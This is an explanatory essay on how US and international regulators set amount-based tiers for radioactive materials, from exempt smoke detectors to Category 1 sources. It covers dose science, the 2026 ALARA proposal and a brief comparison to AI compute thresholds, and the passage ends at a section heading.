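# Amount-based tiers for radioactive materials, and what they offer as a model for AI thresholds

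## Radioactive amounts, doses and the agencies that set the tiers

The atoms in radioactive materials break down spontaneously and give off radiation. Hospitals use these materials to treat tumors, road crews use them to measure the density of fresh asphalt, and many home smoke detectors contain a tiny amount. The danger ranges from negligible to fatal within minutes, so governments regulate radioactive materials in tiers. Very small amounts require no permission, while very large amounts require a license, secure storage and staff who have passed background checks. In the United States, the main regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes a ranking of radioactive sources that countries can use for their upper tiers.

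### Activity and dose

Regulators measure the amount of a radioactive material by its activity, the number of its atoms that decay in a given time. The international unit is the becquerel (Bq), one decay per second. The older unit, still common in American rules, is the curie (Ci), equal to 37 billion Bq (US Environmental Protection Agency [EPA], 2022). Because the becquerel is tiny and the curie is large, prefixes are common. A microcurie is 37,000 Bq, and a terabecquerel, a trillion becquerels, is about 27 Ci.

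Weight would be a very poor substitute for activity because radionuclides differ so much in activity per pound. A pound of uranium-238 has an activity of 0.00015 curies (Ci) and a pound of cobalt-60 nearly 518,000 Ci, according to the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's (ORISE) *Guidance for Radiation Accident Management*. (The number identifies the radionuclide, a particular unstable form of the element.) One curie of uranium-238 therefore weighs about three metric tons, and one curie of cobalt-60 weighs less than a milligram.

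Dose is a different quantity that describes what happens to a person. Absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, measured in grays (Gy) or rads, with 1 Gy equal to 100 rad. Some types of radiation do more damage than others for the same energy, so specialists apply a correction and express the result in sieverts (Sv) or rem, with 1 Sv equal to 100 rem and 1 millisievert (mSv) equal to 100 millirem (mrem). According to the NRC's *Measuring Radiation*, a page for the public, the correction doesn't change the figure for beta particles and gamma rays but raises it for alpha particles and neutrons.

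According to the same NRC page, a person receives 1 mrem from living three days in Atlanta or two in Denver. The NRC also estimates 1 mrem for a coast-to-coast flight, while Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, reports 3.5 mrem. Pappas puts the average American's yearly dose at about 620 mrem from all sources, natural and human-made. The legal limit is 100 mrem a year for a member of the public and 5,000 mrem a year for a worker. The average can exceed the public limit because the limit excludes background radiation and a patient's own medical scans, according to the text of the rule in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

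Equal activities can produce very different doses. One curie of cobalt-60 and one curie of tritium, the form of hydrogen that makes some exit signs glow, both undergo 37 billion decays a second. Each cobalt-60 decay releases two gamma rays totaling about 2.5 million electronvolts, and gamma rays pass through the body. Each tritium decay releases an electron that averages less than 6,000 electronvolts and is stopped by the dead outer layer of the skin. Someone standing one meter from the bare cobalt would receive roughly 1.3 rem an hour and reach the public's annual limit in under five minutes. Someone one meter from the tritium would receive almost no dose unless the gas escaped and they took it into the body.

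The harm from alpha emitters such as americium-241, the usual material in smoke detectors, also depends on whether they are inside the body. A sheet of paper stops alpha particles, so a sealed speck of americium is close to harmless outside the body, but the same speck in the lungs does more harm than its energy alone would suggest. Activity also falls with time, halving every 5.3 years for cobalt-60 and about every 430 years for americium-241.

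So a limit in curies makes sense only for a specific radionuclide, which is why the regulations contain long tables. But a regulator can know activity in advance because it is a property of the object, and a manufacturer can print it on the label. Dose depends on distance, shielding, time and whether the material gets inside someone, none of which anyone knows until the accident happens.

### Injury above a level, and risk without one

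Radiation harms people in two ways, and they call for different kinds of limit.

Deterministic effects are injuries, such as burns and radiation sickness, that appear above some level of dose and get worse as the dose rises. The NRC's glossary entry *Deterministic effect* includes both properties in its definition, but says only that scientists believe the threshold exists. Radiation sickness follows a whole-body dose of about 0.7 Gy or more over a short period. A thousand curies of bare cobalt-60 would deliver that dose at one meter in about three minutes. One curie would take more than two days, and a dose spread over that long does less damage.

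Stochastic effects, chiefly cancer, occur by chance, and a larger dose makes them more likely but not more severe. Regulators assume that the probability rises linearly with dose and that no dose is entirely safe, an assumption called the linear no-threshold model. The NRC adopted this model for its current limits in 1991 as a matter of policy, in the absence of convincing evidence for a threshold.

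The evidence for the straight line is good at high doses and poor at low ones. Much of it comes from survivors of the atomic bombs, whose risk of solid cancers is proportional to dose down to about 100 mGy, according to the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). The NRC quotes this independent expert body's advice at length in a rule it proposed in July 2026. Below 100 mGy, ordinary variation in cancer deaths hides any effect. By the NRC's calculation, as Pappas reports it, an extra 100 mrem every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. A difference of that size is almost impossible to detect in a real population, and on a straight line 1 mrem a year would add a hundredth as much.

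People still disagree about whether regulators should nevertheless draw a firm line at low doses. In 2015 three petitions asked the NRC to abandon the linear model, partly on the ground that small doses are good for people. The NRC refused in 2021, noting that no authoritative scientific advisory body supported that idea as a basis for regulation. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to reconsider the model and to consider "determinate" limits. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency considered a go/no-go system but rejected it because the science does not currently support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe.

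The NRC instead proposed to drop the duty to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Operators would not have to reduce a public dose already under 25 mrem a year. Between 25 and 100 mrem, they could weigh costs against benefits, but they would still have to stay below 100. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that under the old duty "The 'reasonable' part got lost" and people drove doses as low as they could. Amir Bahadori, who directs the nuclear engineering program at Kansas State University, pointed out that public doses are now well below 25 mrem, but was not sure they would stay there without ALARA.

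The top and bottom tiers rest on different reasoning. DOE's *Categorization of Radioactive Sealed Sources* explains that the IAEA's ranking takes deterministic injury into account, along with the quantity and type of source. Such injury does not occur below a certain dose, which gives regulators something like a natural line for the top tiers. At the bottom, where regulators decide what anyone may own without a license, the worry is mostly a small chance of cancer, so they have to set the line by judging how much risk is acceptable.

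The line between deterministic and stochastic effects is not always clear. The glossary gives cataracts as an example of a deterministic effect, and the ICRP suggests a nominal threshold of 0.5 Gy for them. But the NRC acknowledges that some research suggests cataracts that impair vision may be stochastic. Scientists estimate these biological thresholds and can revise them.

### Who decides

Congress gave the NRC authority over three classes of material. Byproduct material is what nuclear processes create or make radioactive, source material is natural uranium and thorium, and special nuclear material is processed or enriched material that can fuel a reactor. Most of the objects in the tiers contain byproduct material.

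States do most of the licensing. Section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC hand over much of its authority to a state, known as an Agreement State, if it finds the state's program adequate to protect health and safety and compatible with its own. When it proposed new licensing rules in May 2026, the NRC (2026) counted 40 Agreement States with about 20,000 licensees, compared with roughly 2,700 specific licenses of its own. Indiana became the 41st on September 30, taking over about 213 medical, academic and industrial licenses, according to Newsroom America's *Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight* (2026). Indiana now issues those licenses, inspects the holders and enforces the rules, and the NRC periodically reviews the state's program.

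The IAEA has no such power over hospitals or factories. Its safety standards bind only the countries that adopt them and the projects that the agency assists. Its Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which contains the five categories, is not a treaty, and countries choose which parts to adopt. The United States, for example, wrote only Categories 1 and 2 into its regulations.

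The NRC has been just as selective with the ICRP, whose recommendations also have no legal force of their own. The ICRP lowered its recommended limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years. The NRC declined to adopt the lower limit and still allows 50 mSv a year.

### The ladder from exempt to Category 1

The table lists the US tiers from lowest to highest, as they stood before the changes the NRC proposed in 2026. The last column gives the IAEA category each example usually falls into.

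| US tier | What the holder needs | Everyday example | Usual IAEA category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | No license for the owner, although the maker or distributor needs one | Household smoke detector | 5, or too small to rank |
| General license | Permission that the regulation itself grants to anyone who meets its terms, sometimes with registration | Fixed level gauge on a factory tank | 3 or 4 |
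| Specific license | Permission that a regulator issues to a named applicant after reviewing an application | Portable gauge that a road crew uses to test asphalt | 4 |
| Specific license plus Category 2 security duties | The same, with controls on who can reach the source | Radiography camera that inspects pipe welds | 2 |
| Specific license plus Category 1 security duties | The same, with the strictest rules, especially in transport | Cobalt-60 machine for cancer therapy | 1 |

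License types and IAEA categories are two different scales that overlap. A license type determines what permission the holder needs. An IAEA category ranks how badly a source could hurt someone if nobody had it under control, using a reference activity for each radionuclide called the D value. According to the NRC's *Categories of radiation sources*, a Category 1 source would probably kill a person who stayed close to it, unshielded, for a few minutes to an hour, while a Category 5 source cannot cause permanent injury.

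Gauges show that a more dangerous source does not always require a stricter license. Fixed level gauges typically belong to Category 3 and portable gauges to Category 4, so the fixed gauge usually holds the more dangerous source. Yet a factory can hold a fixed gauge under a general license, while a contractor with a portable one has needed a specific license. This is because a general license relies on the design of the whole device, including its built-in shielding and a housing bolted to a tank, while the category is based on the harm the bare source could do.

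A holder can also change tiers without any change in the hazard. In May 2026 the NRC proposed a "standard general license" for portable gauges, among other things. A company would register, pay a fee and certify that it understood the conditions. It would need a full application only if it wanted to work in a non-standard way. The source in the gauge and its category would stay the same. In April the NRC also proposed rewriting the security rules for the top tiers, in *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026). A timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank, shows both rules becoming final on March 31, 2027, about four months after the deadline in the president's order.

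### Why AI policy writers look at this system

Writers on AI policy are interested in the radioactive tiers because the tiers express a hazard as a number that someone can check in advance. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. A capability threshold is a described ability of a model, such as giving serious help with a weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards. Compute thresholds look more like limits on radioactive activity, since a developer can estimate the number before training starts, while capability thresholds look more like the injuries that define the IAEA's categories.

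## Setting the amount below which no license is needed

The lowest threshold separates material that anyone may own from material that needs a license. To set it, regulators choose a yearly dose they consider trivial, work out how a person could plausibly receive it, and calculate the activity that would deliver it. They put the result in a table, so an owner only has to compare the number on the label with the one in the table.

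### From a trivial dose to an activity

The IAEA's version of this calculation underlies its 2014 basic safety standards, GSR Part 3. A country can exempt a use of radioactive material if nobody is likely to receive more than about 10 microsieverts (1 mrem) a year from it. For unlikely events, such as a fire in the room holding the source, the standards allow up to 1 mSv. The two limits are equivalent if the event has about a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, since a hundredth of 1 mSv is 10 microsieverts.

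The figure of 10 microsieverts came from a judgment about how people treat small risks. In 1988 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency suggested that people generally disregard a yearly risk of death between one in a million and one in ten million. They put the dose that carries this risk at a few tens of microsieverts a year. Because one person might be near several exempt sources, they allowed about 10 microsieverts a year for each use. The average American receives that much from all sources of radiation in about 14 hours.

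The exemption values in GSR Part 3 for modest amounts of material go back to a 1993 study for the European Commission. The study modeled exposure to each radionuclide during ordinary use at work, in an accident such as a spill or a fire, and after disposal in a landfill. It estimated the dose from radiation at a distance, from skin contact, and from breathing in or swallowing the material. The limit for each radionuclide was based on the smallest activity that would reach the dose criterion by any of these routes.

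A simplified calculation for cobalt-60, using only one route, shows the arithmetic. Suppose a worker spends 100 hours a year one meter from a bare speck of it. One curie gives about 1.3 rem an hour at that distance, which comes to 0.35 microsieverts an hour for each million becquerels. So:

activity = 10 µSv ÷ (100 hours × 0.35 µSv per hour per million Bq) ≈ 290,000 Bq

The modelers then rounded to a power of ten, so any value between 30,000 and 300,000 Bq became 100,000 Bq. GSR Part 3 lists 100,000 Bq (about 2.7 microcuries) for cobalt-60.

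The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the worker spent 90 hours near the source instead of 100, the calculation would give about 320,000 Bq, which would round to 1 million. A 10 percent change in one assumption would raise the limit tenfold, unless another exposure route then gave a lower figure. The limit is reasonable only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

GSR Part 3 sets a concentration limit and a total activity limit for each radionuclide, and material that stays within either one is exempt. The concentration limit for cobalt-60 is 10 Bq per gram. These values apply to amounts up to about a tonne. For bulk solids, such as rubble or scrap metal, the cobalt-60 limit drops to 0.1 Bq per gram, because a person can spend much longer near a much larger amount of the material.

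### The American tables

US rules exempt radioactive material by concentration, by quantity or by type of product. The concentration and quantity exemptions use lists of numerical limits. The product exemptions, which cover smoke detectors, depend on the design of the whole item.

Section 30.14 of the eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability to Domestic Licensing of Byproduct Material* lets anyone hold a product or material without a license if its concentration of radioactive material stays within the limits in Schedule A. The limit for cobalt-60 in a solid is 0.0005 microcuries per gram, or about 18.5 Bq per gram, which is close to the IAEA's 10. The limit for tritium is about 1,100 Bq per gram, compared with the IAEA's 1 million. Cesium-137 and strontium-90 have no exempt concentration. Neither is on the list, and the default for unlisted beta and gamma emitters covers only those with half-lives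 under three years, while theirs are about 30 years.

A company can't use the concentration rule to avoid licensing by diluting its radioactive material. Anyone who adds radioactive material to a product they know will go to exempt owners needs a license to do so. A manufacturer that passes on such a product is exempt only if a licensee added the material and the product isn't a food, drink, cosmetic or drug.

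The rule for exempt quantities is simpler. Under section 30.18, a person needs no license for individual quantities that are each within the limits in Schedule B, which lists activities in microcuries. The table compares some of these limits with the values in GSR Part 3.

| Radionuclide | US exempt quantity | IAEA exempt activity | More permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tritium | 1,000 microcuries (37 million Bq) | 1 billion Bq | IAEA, 27 times |
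| Iodine-131 | 1 microcurie (37,000 Bq) | 1 million Bq | IAEA, 27 times |
| Cobalt-60 | 1 microcurie (37,000 Bq) | 100,000 Bq | IAEA, 2.7 times |
| Strontium-90 | 0.1 microcurie (3,700 Bq) | 10,000 Bq | IAEA, 2.7 times |
| Polonium-210 | 0.1 microcurie (3,700 Bq) | 10,000 Bq | IAEA, 2.7 times |
| Cesium-137 | 10 microcuries (370,000 Bq) | 10,000 Bq | US, 37 times |
| Americium-241 | None in Schedule B | 10,000 Bq | IAEA |

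Byproduct material not listed in Schedule B has a default exempt quantity of 0.1 microcurie, unless it emits alpha particles. An unlisted alpha emitter has no exempt quantity, so its owner needs either a license or a product exemption, however small the amount. This caution makes sense given how much harm alpha emitters do inside the body. Polonium-210 is an alpha emitter, but it is on the list and so has an exempt quantity.

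Americium-241 shows how narrow the exceptions are. Under the eCFR text, 0.05 microcurie of it is an exempt quantity only in a source used to calibrate a radiation-measuring instrument. A household smoke detector may contain 20 times as much because the product exemption covers the detector.

### Why the two lists disagree

The two lists disagree partly because they use different units. Both use powers of ten, but one is in microcuries and the other in becquerels, so their values can never match exactly. This explains a gap of 2.7 times, but gaps of 27 and 37 times need another explanation.

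The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, used an older method to set the amounts in Schedule B, which it adopted in 1970. For each radionuclide, it calculated how much a person would inhale in a year of breathing air at the highest concentration then allowed for the public, and how much would produce about 1 mrem an hour at 10 centimeters. It then rounded the smaller amount. For cobalt-60, the two calculations give about 2 and about 8 microcuries, and Schedule B lists 1.

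In effect, the method assumes that the owner inhales the entire source. That is a strict assumption for tritium and iodine-131, which are dangerous mainly inside the body. The IAEA's values for those two are much higher because the European modelers assumed that a person would take in only a small part of the source.

For cesium-137, by contrast, the American limit is much higher than the European one. Someone breathing air at the old limit for a year would take in a little under 4 microcuries, and rounding raised that to the American limit of 10. The European figure is probably lower because the modelers also counted the dose to the skin from handling a source, and cesium-137 gives off fairly energetic beta particles. Someone who spent 100 hours a year one meter from 10 microcuries would receive about a third of a millirem, which looks harmless. Holding the source in the fingers for hours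 would give the skin a larger dose, and whether the American limit is lax depends on how likely one thinks that is.

The limits also apply to different amounts. GSR Part 3 applies its limit to the total amount of a radionuclide on the premises at one time, while the American limit applies to each individual quantity, and an owner may have more than one.

### The ban on combining exempt quantities

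Each piece is counted separately, so ten cobalt-60 sources of 1 microcurie each are all exempt, even though together they give off as much radiation as one 10-microcurie source, which isn't. To address this, paragraph (e) of section 30.18, in the eCFR's *Exempt quantities*, forbids anyone to combine exempt quantities into a total above the Schedule B limit "for purposes of producing an increased radiation level".

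The ban depends on purpose as well as on amount. A school may keep a dozen exempt sources in a cupboard for separate experiments, but it may not combine them to make one stronger source. The paragraph does not limit how many sources a person may own, so a large collection is allowed as long as the owner uses them separately.

Limits on the seller partly make up for this. A company that distributes exempt quantities commercially needs a specific license. It may transfer no more than ten per transaction, and it must package each one separately and warn the buyer not to combine them. A buyer could still place several orders, and regulators might not know, since exempt owners don't register. Regulators accept that gap because the amounts are so small. A thousand exempt cobalt-60 sources would together hold one thousandth of a curie.

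The one exception is for material already combined in a device in use before May 3, 1999. On that date the NRC sent licensees a letter about "bundling" exempt sources inside a device. Manufacturers had been treating a device as exempt because each source in it was exempt, even though the device as a whole exceeded the limit. The NRC wrote the ban on bundling into the regulation in 2007.

### A straight line without a safe point

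Regulators could set the floor with more confidence if scientists knew of a dose below which radiation caused no cancer. The linear no-threshold (LNT) model assumes that no such dose exists. The NRC's estimate for an extra 100 mrem a year implies that each rem adds about 0.05 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. At that rate, a dose of 1 mrem every year for life would cause about one extra death per 29,000 people.

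The biological case for the straight line starts with the fact that a single track of radiation can damage DNA. A threshold could exist only if cells repaired all such damage at low doses, or if a single track could not cause it. In its proposed rule of July 2026, the NRC repeats its staff's 2012 conclusion that neither is likely. The body's defenses against tumors work well, but a cancer can get past them, and the staff saw no reason to think these defenses handle radiation damage differently.

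On the other hand, cells respond to low doses and may adapt to them. The same document describes repair mechanisms that "complicate simple linear extrapolation", and notes that the margin of error at very low doses includes the possibility of no effect. Specialists already partly allow for this with a correction factor that reduces the slope of the line at low doses. But the size of the factor is a matter of judgment, and according to the NRC it has made no practical difference to the recommended limits.

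Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) describes two large studies of workers that are still under way, the International Nuclear Workers Study and the Million Person Study. Their results so far support a linear link between cumulative dose and some cancers, even at low doses. A 2020 analysis that the NRC cites concluded that if a threshold exists, it is no higher than 1 rem.

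At the exemption floor, a person who received 1 mrem every year for 70 years would accumulate 70 mrem, far below 1 rem. If radiation did no harm below a threshold near 1 rem, material at the floor would be harmless, and regulators could safely raise the limits. If there is no threshold, the material adds a risk too small for any study to detect. We can't tell from the evidence which is true, but regulators could defend the same floor in either case. They have decided that a certain risk isn't worth the cost of controlling, and can't claim to have discovered a safe level.

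The decision looks different when a great many people are exposed. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, giving 1 mrem to each of 100 million people would cause about 50 cancer deaths, although nobody could identify them. The IAEA's 1996 standards therefore required either a limit on the total dose to the population or an assessment showing that exemption was the best option. GSR Part 3 dropped that test. The ICRP advises against predicting deaths by adding up trivial doses across large populations because the result is too uncertain. That is a fair objection to treating 50 as a forecast, but it doesn't settle whether a regulator may ignore the possibility of those deaths.

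Congress once overruled the NRC on this kind of judgment. In 1990 the agency announced a general policy for practices "below regulatory concern", with a criterion of 10 mrem a year for an individual and 1 mrem for widespread practices. Many people objected to the government declaring some radioactive waste too minor to control, and Congress revoked the policy in 1992. The exemptions in Schedule B survived, although they rest on the same kind of reasoning.

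### The July 2026 proposal

Licensed operators face the related problem of deciding when they have reduced doses enough. If every dose carries some risk, an operator already under the legal limit could always reduce doses a little further. Since the 1970s, the United States has addressed this with ALARA, the duty to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", which the NRC proposed to drop on July 1, 2026.

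The agency would keep the linear model because it found no alternative ready for use in regulation. It objected mainly to how operators and inspectors applied ALARA. According to the NRC, a test of reasonableness had gradually become an expectation that operators would use any available means of reducing a dose, however small the benefit. The amounts operators would spend to avoid the same dose varied widely and were generally well above the NRC's benchmark. The agency also thought that such a vague duty made selective enforcement more likely. In an NRC press release (2026), its chairman, Ho Nieh, said, "Our radiation dose limits remain unchanged", and added that the proposal would remove "unnecessary ambiguity".

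The NRC would replace ALARA with a "graded approach to dose management", in which operators take stronger measures as doses pass fixed levels. Nuclear News reports illustrative levels for workers. An expected dose of 100 mrem a year might trigger radiation training, 500 mrem might trigger individual monitoring, and 5 rem, the annual limit, would require a formal extension. For the public, the first level is 25 mrem a year, and operators wouldn't have to analyze projected doses below it.

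The 25 mrem level is a different kind of floor from the exemption floor. An operator below 25 mrem still has a license and has to meet the other rules, while an exempt owner is outside the licensing system altogether. That difference may justify a figure 25 times as high as the IAEA's. The proposal also wouldn't change the exempt quantities, because the ten parts of the regulations it would amend don't include Part 30, which contains Schedules A and B.

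The limits remain unchanged, with some qualifications. A worker could receive up to twice the annual limit in one year if their five-year average stayed below that limit, and operators could apply for higher public limits in particular cases. The constraint on radioactive releases into the environment would rise from 10 to 25 mrem a year. Nuclear News reports that the NRC estimates this would raise the added risk of fatal cancer over 70 years from 0.04 to 0.09 cases per 100 people. An operator that exceeded 25 mrem would have to consider corrective action, but if the action cost too much, it could propose a new constraint for itself below 100 mrem.

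Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, singled out the change on releases. He warned that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses in some cases, though still under the cap, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, replied in effect that operators would keep doses low anyway: "It's not like we're just going to throw open the doors". Operators do have a reason to limit doses, mainly inside the plant, because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. That gives them much less reason to limit releases that reach the public.

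Health physicists, who specialize in radiation protection, were divided, and some had mixed views themselves. Nicole Martinez, a professor at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, told Nuclear News that she favored the graded language but thought 500 mrem was too high a level to start monitoring individual workers. She preferred 100 mrem. She didn't see how the NRC could extend the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose, which the agency regards as impractical to track. She also worried that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses.

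Martinez was not convinced that the proposal would remove subjectivity instead of replacing it with another kind, and she has a point. Between 25 and 100 mrem, an operator would still have to decide whether a measure was worth its cost, which is what "reasonably" was always supposed to mean. The real gain in clarity is below 25 mrem, where the operator would no longer have to make that decision.

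Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University agreed that people had "consistently misinterpreted" ALARA, and he supported some threshold for public doses. He wanted the NRC to choose the number only after extensive consultation. He argued that the very low limits on releases make it easy to rebut claims that nuclear plants harm their neighbors, and that even small increases would make this harder. He also said the agency had passed over key studies that support the linear model.

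The expected savings are modest. The NRC estimates savings of $9.53 million a year for industry and a little under $1 million for itself and the Agreement States combined. Bahadori called the savings "quite small" and thought they could disappear if workers demanded more pay for higher doses. These estimates fit poorly with the agency's argument that ALARA has imposed significant economic costs. Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors and thinks the main benefit will be faster design and construction of new, smaller ones.

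The Energy Department, which sets its own radiation rules, dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC has moved more slowly. It published its proposal in the Federal Register on July 15, with comments due by August 31 (National Law Review, 2026). In late July the agency expected to finish the rule in the coming months, and the rule was still a proposal when NPR reported on it on August 27 (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). ALARA remains a legal duty for NRC licensees until a final rule takes effect.

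## Smoke detectors and other products exempt by type

A typical household smoke detector contains 1 microcurie or less of americium-241, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Smoke Detectors*. One microcurie is 37,000 Bq, or 3.7 times the IAEA's exempt activity of 10,000 Bq. The American rules on amount are stricter, since Schedule B has no general exempt quantity for americium. If amount were the only test, every American home with one of these detectors would need a license. Owners don't need one because the NRC exempts the detector as a type of product, after considering its design, its purpose and the doses it is likely to cause.

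The americium gives off alpha particles, which knock electrons off air molecules. This lets a small, steady current flow between two charged plates. Smoke drifting between the plates reduces the current, which sets off the alarm.

### How homes got the exemption

Detectors of this kind, called ionization detectors, came into use in the United States in 1951. The first ones contained about 20 microcuries of radium-226, according to *Environmental Assessment of Ionization Chamber Smoke Detectors Containing Am-241* (Belanger, Buckley and Swenson, 1979), a study for the NRC. Manufacturers began to use americium in 1963, and on September 17 of that year the Atomic Energy Commission issued the first license to distribute ionization detectors. The radiation level outside an americium detector was about a hundredth of the level outside a radium one.

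By 1968 companies were distributing about 30,000 americium detectors a year, nearly all for places other than homes. One model at the time contained 80 microcuries. Most users held their detectors under a general license, and a typical system of 15 to 20 units cost about $2,500 before installation. Manufacturers were also developing home systems that they expected to sell for under $50. Three companies petitioned for exemptions, each for a different radionuclide.

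The Atomic Energy Commission's staff answered all three petitions with one proposed rule. *Proposed Amendments to 10 CFR Parts 30 and 32* (1968) would exempt any detector of gases or airborne particles that protected life or property and met a set of dose criteria, whichever radionuclide it contained. The staff thought that detectors could be widely used in homes only if owners didn't need a license, and that the benefit offset the small radiation risk. They also accepted that regulators had no practical way to control how owners disposed of old detectors, most of which would go out with the trash.

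The exemption dates from April 1969 and is now section 30.20 of the NRC's rules. The first license under it, in September 1969, covered a detector with about 80 microcuries, roughly 300 times the activity the IAEA now exempts. That was possible because a detector qualifies under section 30.20 based on the doses it could cause, with no limit in microcuries.

The amount of americium in each detector fell anyway as small home models took over the market. Belanger and colleagues put the average at about 80 microcuries in 1970 and 3.2 in 1978. Over the same years, annual distribution rose from about 60,000 detectors to 14.2 million, so the total americium distributed each year grew almost tenfold, from 4.7 to 45.6 curies.

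By 2007 the design had become standard, and almost every model used a foil with 1 microcurie or less. The NRC (2007) then added a simpler exemption for such detectors, section 30.15(a)(7), and estimated that 97 of the 106 approved models would qualify. Distributors of qualifying models don't have to submit a dose assessment, because the agency had already seen many for nearly identical products. A detector with 4 microcuries, or with nickel-63, can still qualify under section 30.20.

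The NRC eventually set a limit of 1 microcurie for smoke detectors, as a shortcut that replaces a dose calculation people had already done many times. The shortcut covers only americium in a foil. Two manufacturers complained that they couldn't keep every source at or below exactly 1 microcurie. The NRC replied that the limit applies to the expected activity printed on the label, and that it accepted some variation in manufacturing.

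### Other exempt products, and the ban on frivolous ones

Section 30.15 exempts various other products, each with its own limit. Marine compasses may contain up to 750 millicuries of tritium gas if they were made before December 17, 2007. That limit is 750 times the exempt quantity for tritium. An electron tube may contain up to 1 microcurie of cobalt-60, the same as the exempt quantity.

The exemptions also depend on a product's purpose. Section 30.19 exempts self-luminous products, which glow because they contain tritium, krypton-85 or promethium-147, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) excludes toys, adornments and products "primarily for frivolous purposes". A glowing trinket would not qualify even if it gave its owner no more radiation than a glowing instrument dial. The regulators were considering whether a product was worth even a very small risk, which can't be determined from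 a table of activities.

Exemptions of this kind can become outdated. Most of them dated from before 1970, but the NRC didn't review them systematically until the 1990s. The review found no significant problems with the exempt products then in use. In 2007 the NRC removed several exemptions that nobody was using, including those for car lock illuminators and thermostat dials. One obsolete exemption, which had stayed in the rules for decades, covered resins containing scandium-46, designed for use in oil wells. Preliminary estimates suggested that the resins could cause doses too high for an exempt product.

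### What the maker has to prove

Under section 30.20 in the eCFR, a person may acquire, use and pass on a detector without a license if it came from a company with a specific license under section 32.26. Only the NRC can issue that company's license, even if the company is in an Agreement State, because these products end up all over the country.

An applicant under section 32.26 describes how the detector is built, tests prototypes under normal and severe conditions, and estimates the doses people will receive at each stage of the product's life. Once licensed, the company has to check the quality of its detectors, label each one and keep records. The table gives the dose criteria, as Belanger and colleagues set them out.

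| Situation | Whole body | Hands, feet or a small patch of skin | Most other organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use, handling and disposal, in a year | 5 mrem | 75 mrem | 15 mrem |
| Dose that a failure may exceed no more than once a year per 10,000 detectors distributed | 500 mrem | 7,500 mrem | 1,500 mrem |
| Dose that a failure may exceed no more than once a year per million detectors distributed | 15,000 mrem | 200,000 mrem | 50,000 mrem |

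The 5 mrem criterion for normal use is five times the IAEA's figure for a trivial dose. The criterion applies to a single detector in a home and to the stacks that build up in a warehouse or shop, but not to an owner who collects detectors.

The accident criteria are also set per detector and don't tighten as sales grow. Read literally, they would allow 100 million detectors to cause 100 accidents a year with whole-body doses above 15,000 mrem, three times a worker's annual limit. Real americium detectors are far safer than that, but the criteria alone don't guarantee it.

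### What the dose studies found

Belanger and colleagues followed 14 million detectors, each with 3 microcuries, from the factory through ten years of use to a landfill or an incinerator. Where they lacked data, they chose cautious values. Everyone's doses added up to 1,100 person-rem, mostly from the weak gamma rays that reach people in their homes. They estimated that this would cause about 0.1 fatal cancers. The NRC's current risk estimate, about 0.05 percentage points per rem, would give about 0.55.

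Two years later, O'Donnell, Etnier and colleagues (1981) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory examined individual doses in more detail in *An Assessment of Radiation Doses from Residential Smoke Detectors that Contain Americium-241*. They assumed that 10 million detectors, again with 3 microcuries each, went to 5 million homes. They described a typical year for each group of people, from truck drivers to garbage collectors, and calculated the doses with a computer program. A homeowner who slept 1.8 meters from one detector, with a second in the hall, received 0.0039 mrem a year. A partner who spent more time at home received 0.005 mrem. With both detectors in the hall, the homeowner's dose fell to 0.001 mrem.

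The total came to 38 person-rem a year. Shoppers walking past store displays accounted for 11 of these. Each shopper received only about 0.00005 mrem, but the study assumed there were about 200 million of them.

Belanger and colleagues assumed that half the americium leaching out of detectors in landfills in a year would reach groundwater in about the same time. The Oak Ridge team called this "unrealistically conservative" and used 2.5 percent instead. In an earlier soil experiment, americium had moved down no more than 20 centimeters after the equivalent of ten years of rain.

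The third study, the NRC's *Systematic Radiological Assessment of Exemptions for Source and Byproduct Materials* (2001), covered exempt products generally. It found that people with two modern detectors at home, each containing 1 microcurie or less, receive under 0.002 mrem a year. This agrees well with the Oak Ridge results, which come to between 0.0003 and 0.0017 mrem when divided by three to allow for the weaker sources. The NRC compares 0.002 mrem to 12 hours of natural background on the East Coast, but that must be a mistake, because the average American receives 620 mrem a year from all sources, or 0.002 mrem in under two minutes.

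A smoke detector with 3.7 times the IAEA's exempt activity delivers less than a five-hundredth of the 1 mrem a year on which the IAEA bases its limits. The general limit has to account for americium in any form, including a powder that someone could breathe in. In a detector, the americium sits between layers of metal, and the NRC says less than 0.1 percent would escape in a fire.

Swallowing a source is the worst case for an individual. The NRC's 2001 study estimated the dose from a single source at 600 mrem, six times the public's annual limit. Belanger and colleagues describe a woman who swallowed two sources of 2.5 microcuries each. The sources passed through her in 16 and 24 days and lost slightly less than 1 percent of their americium on the way. From that loss, Belanger and colleagues calculated a whole-body dose of 2.7 mrem. The NRC's estimate is much higher, probably because it assumed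 that more of the americium gets out.

### The lives saved

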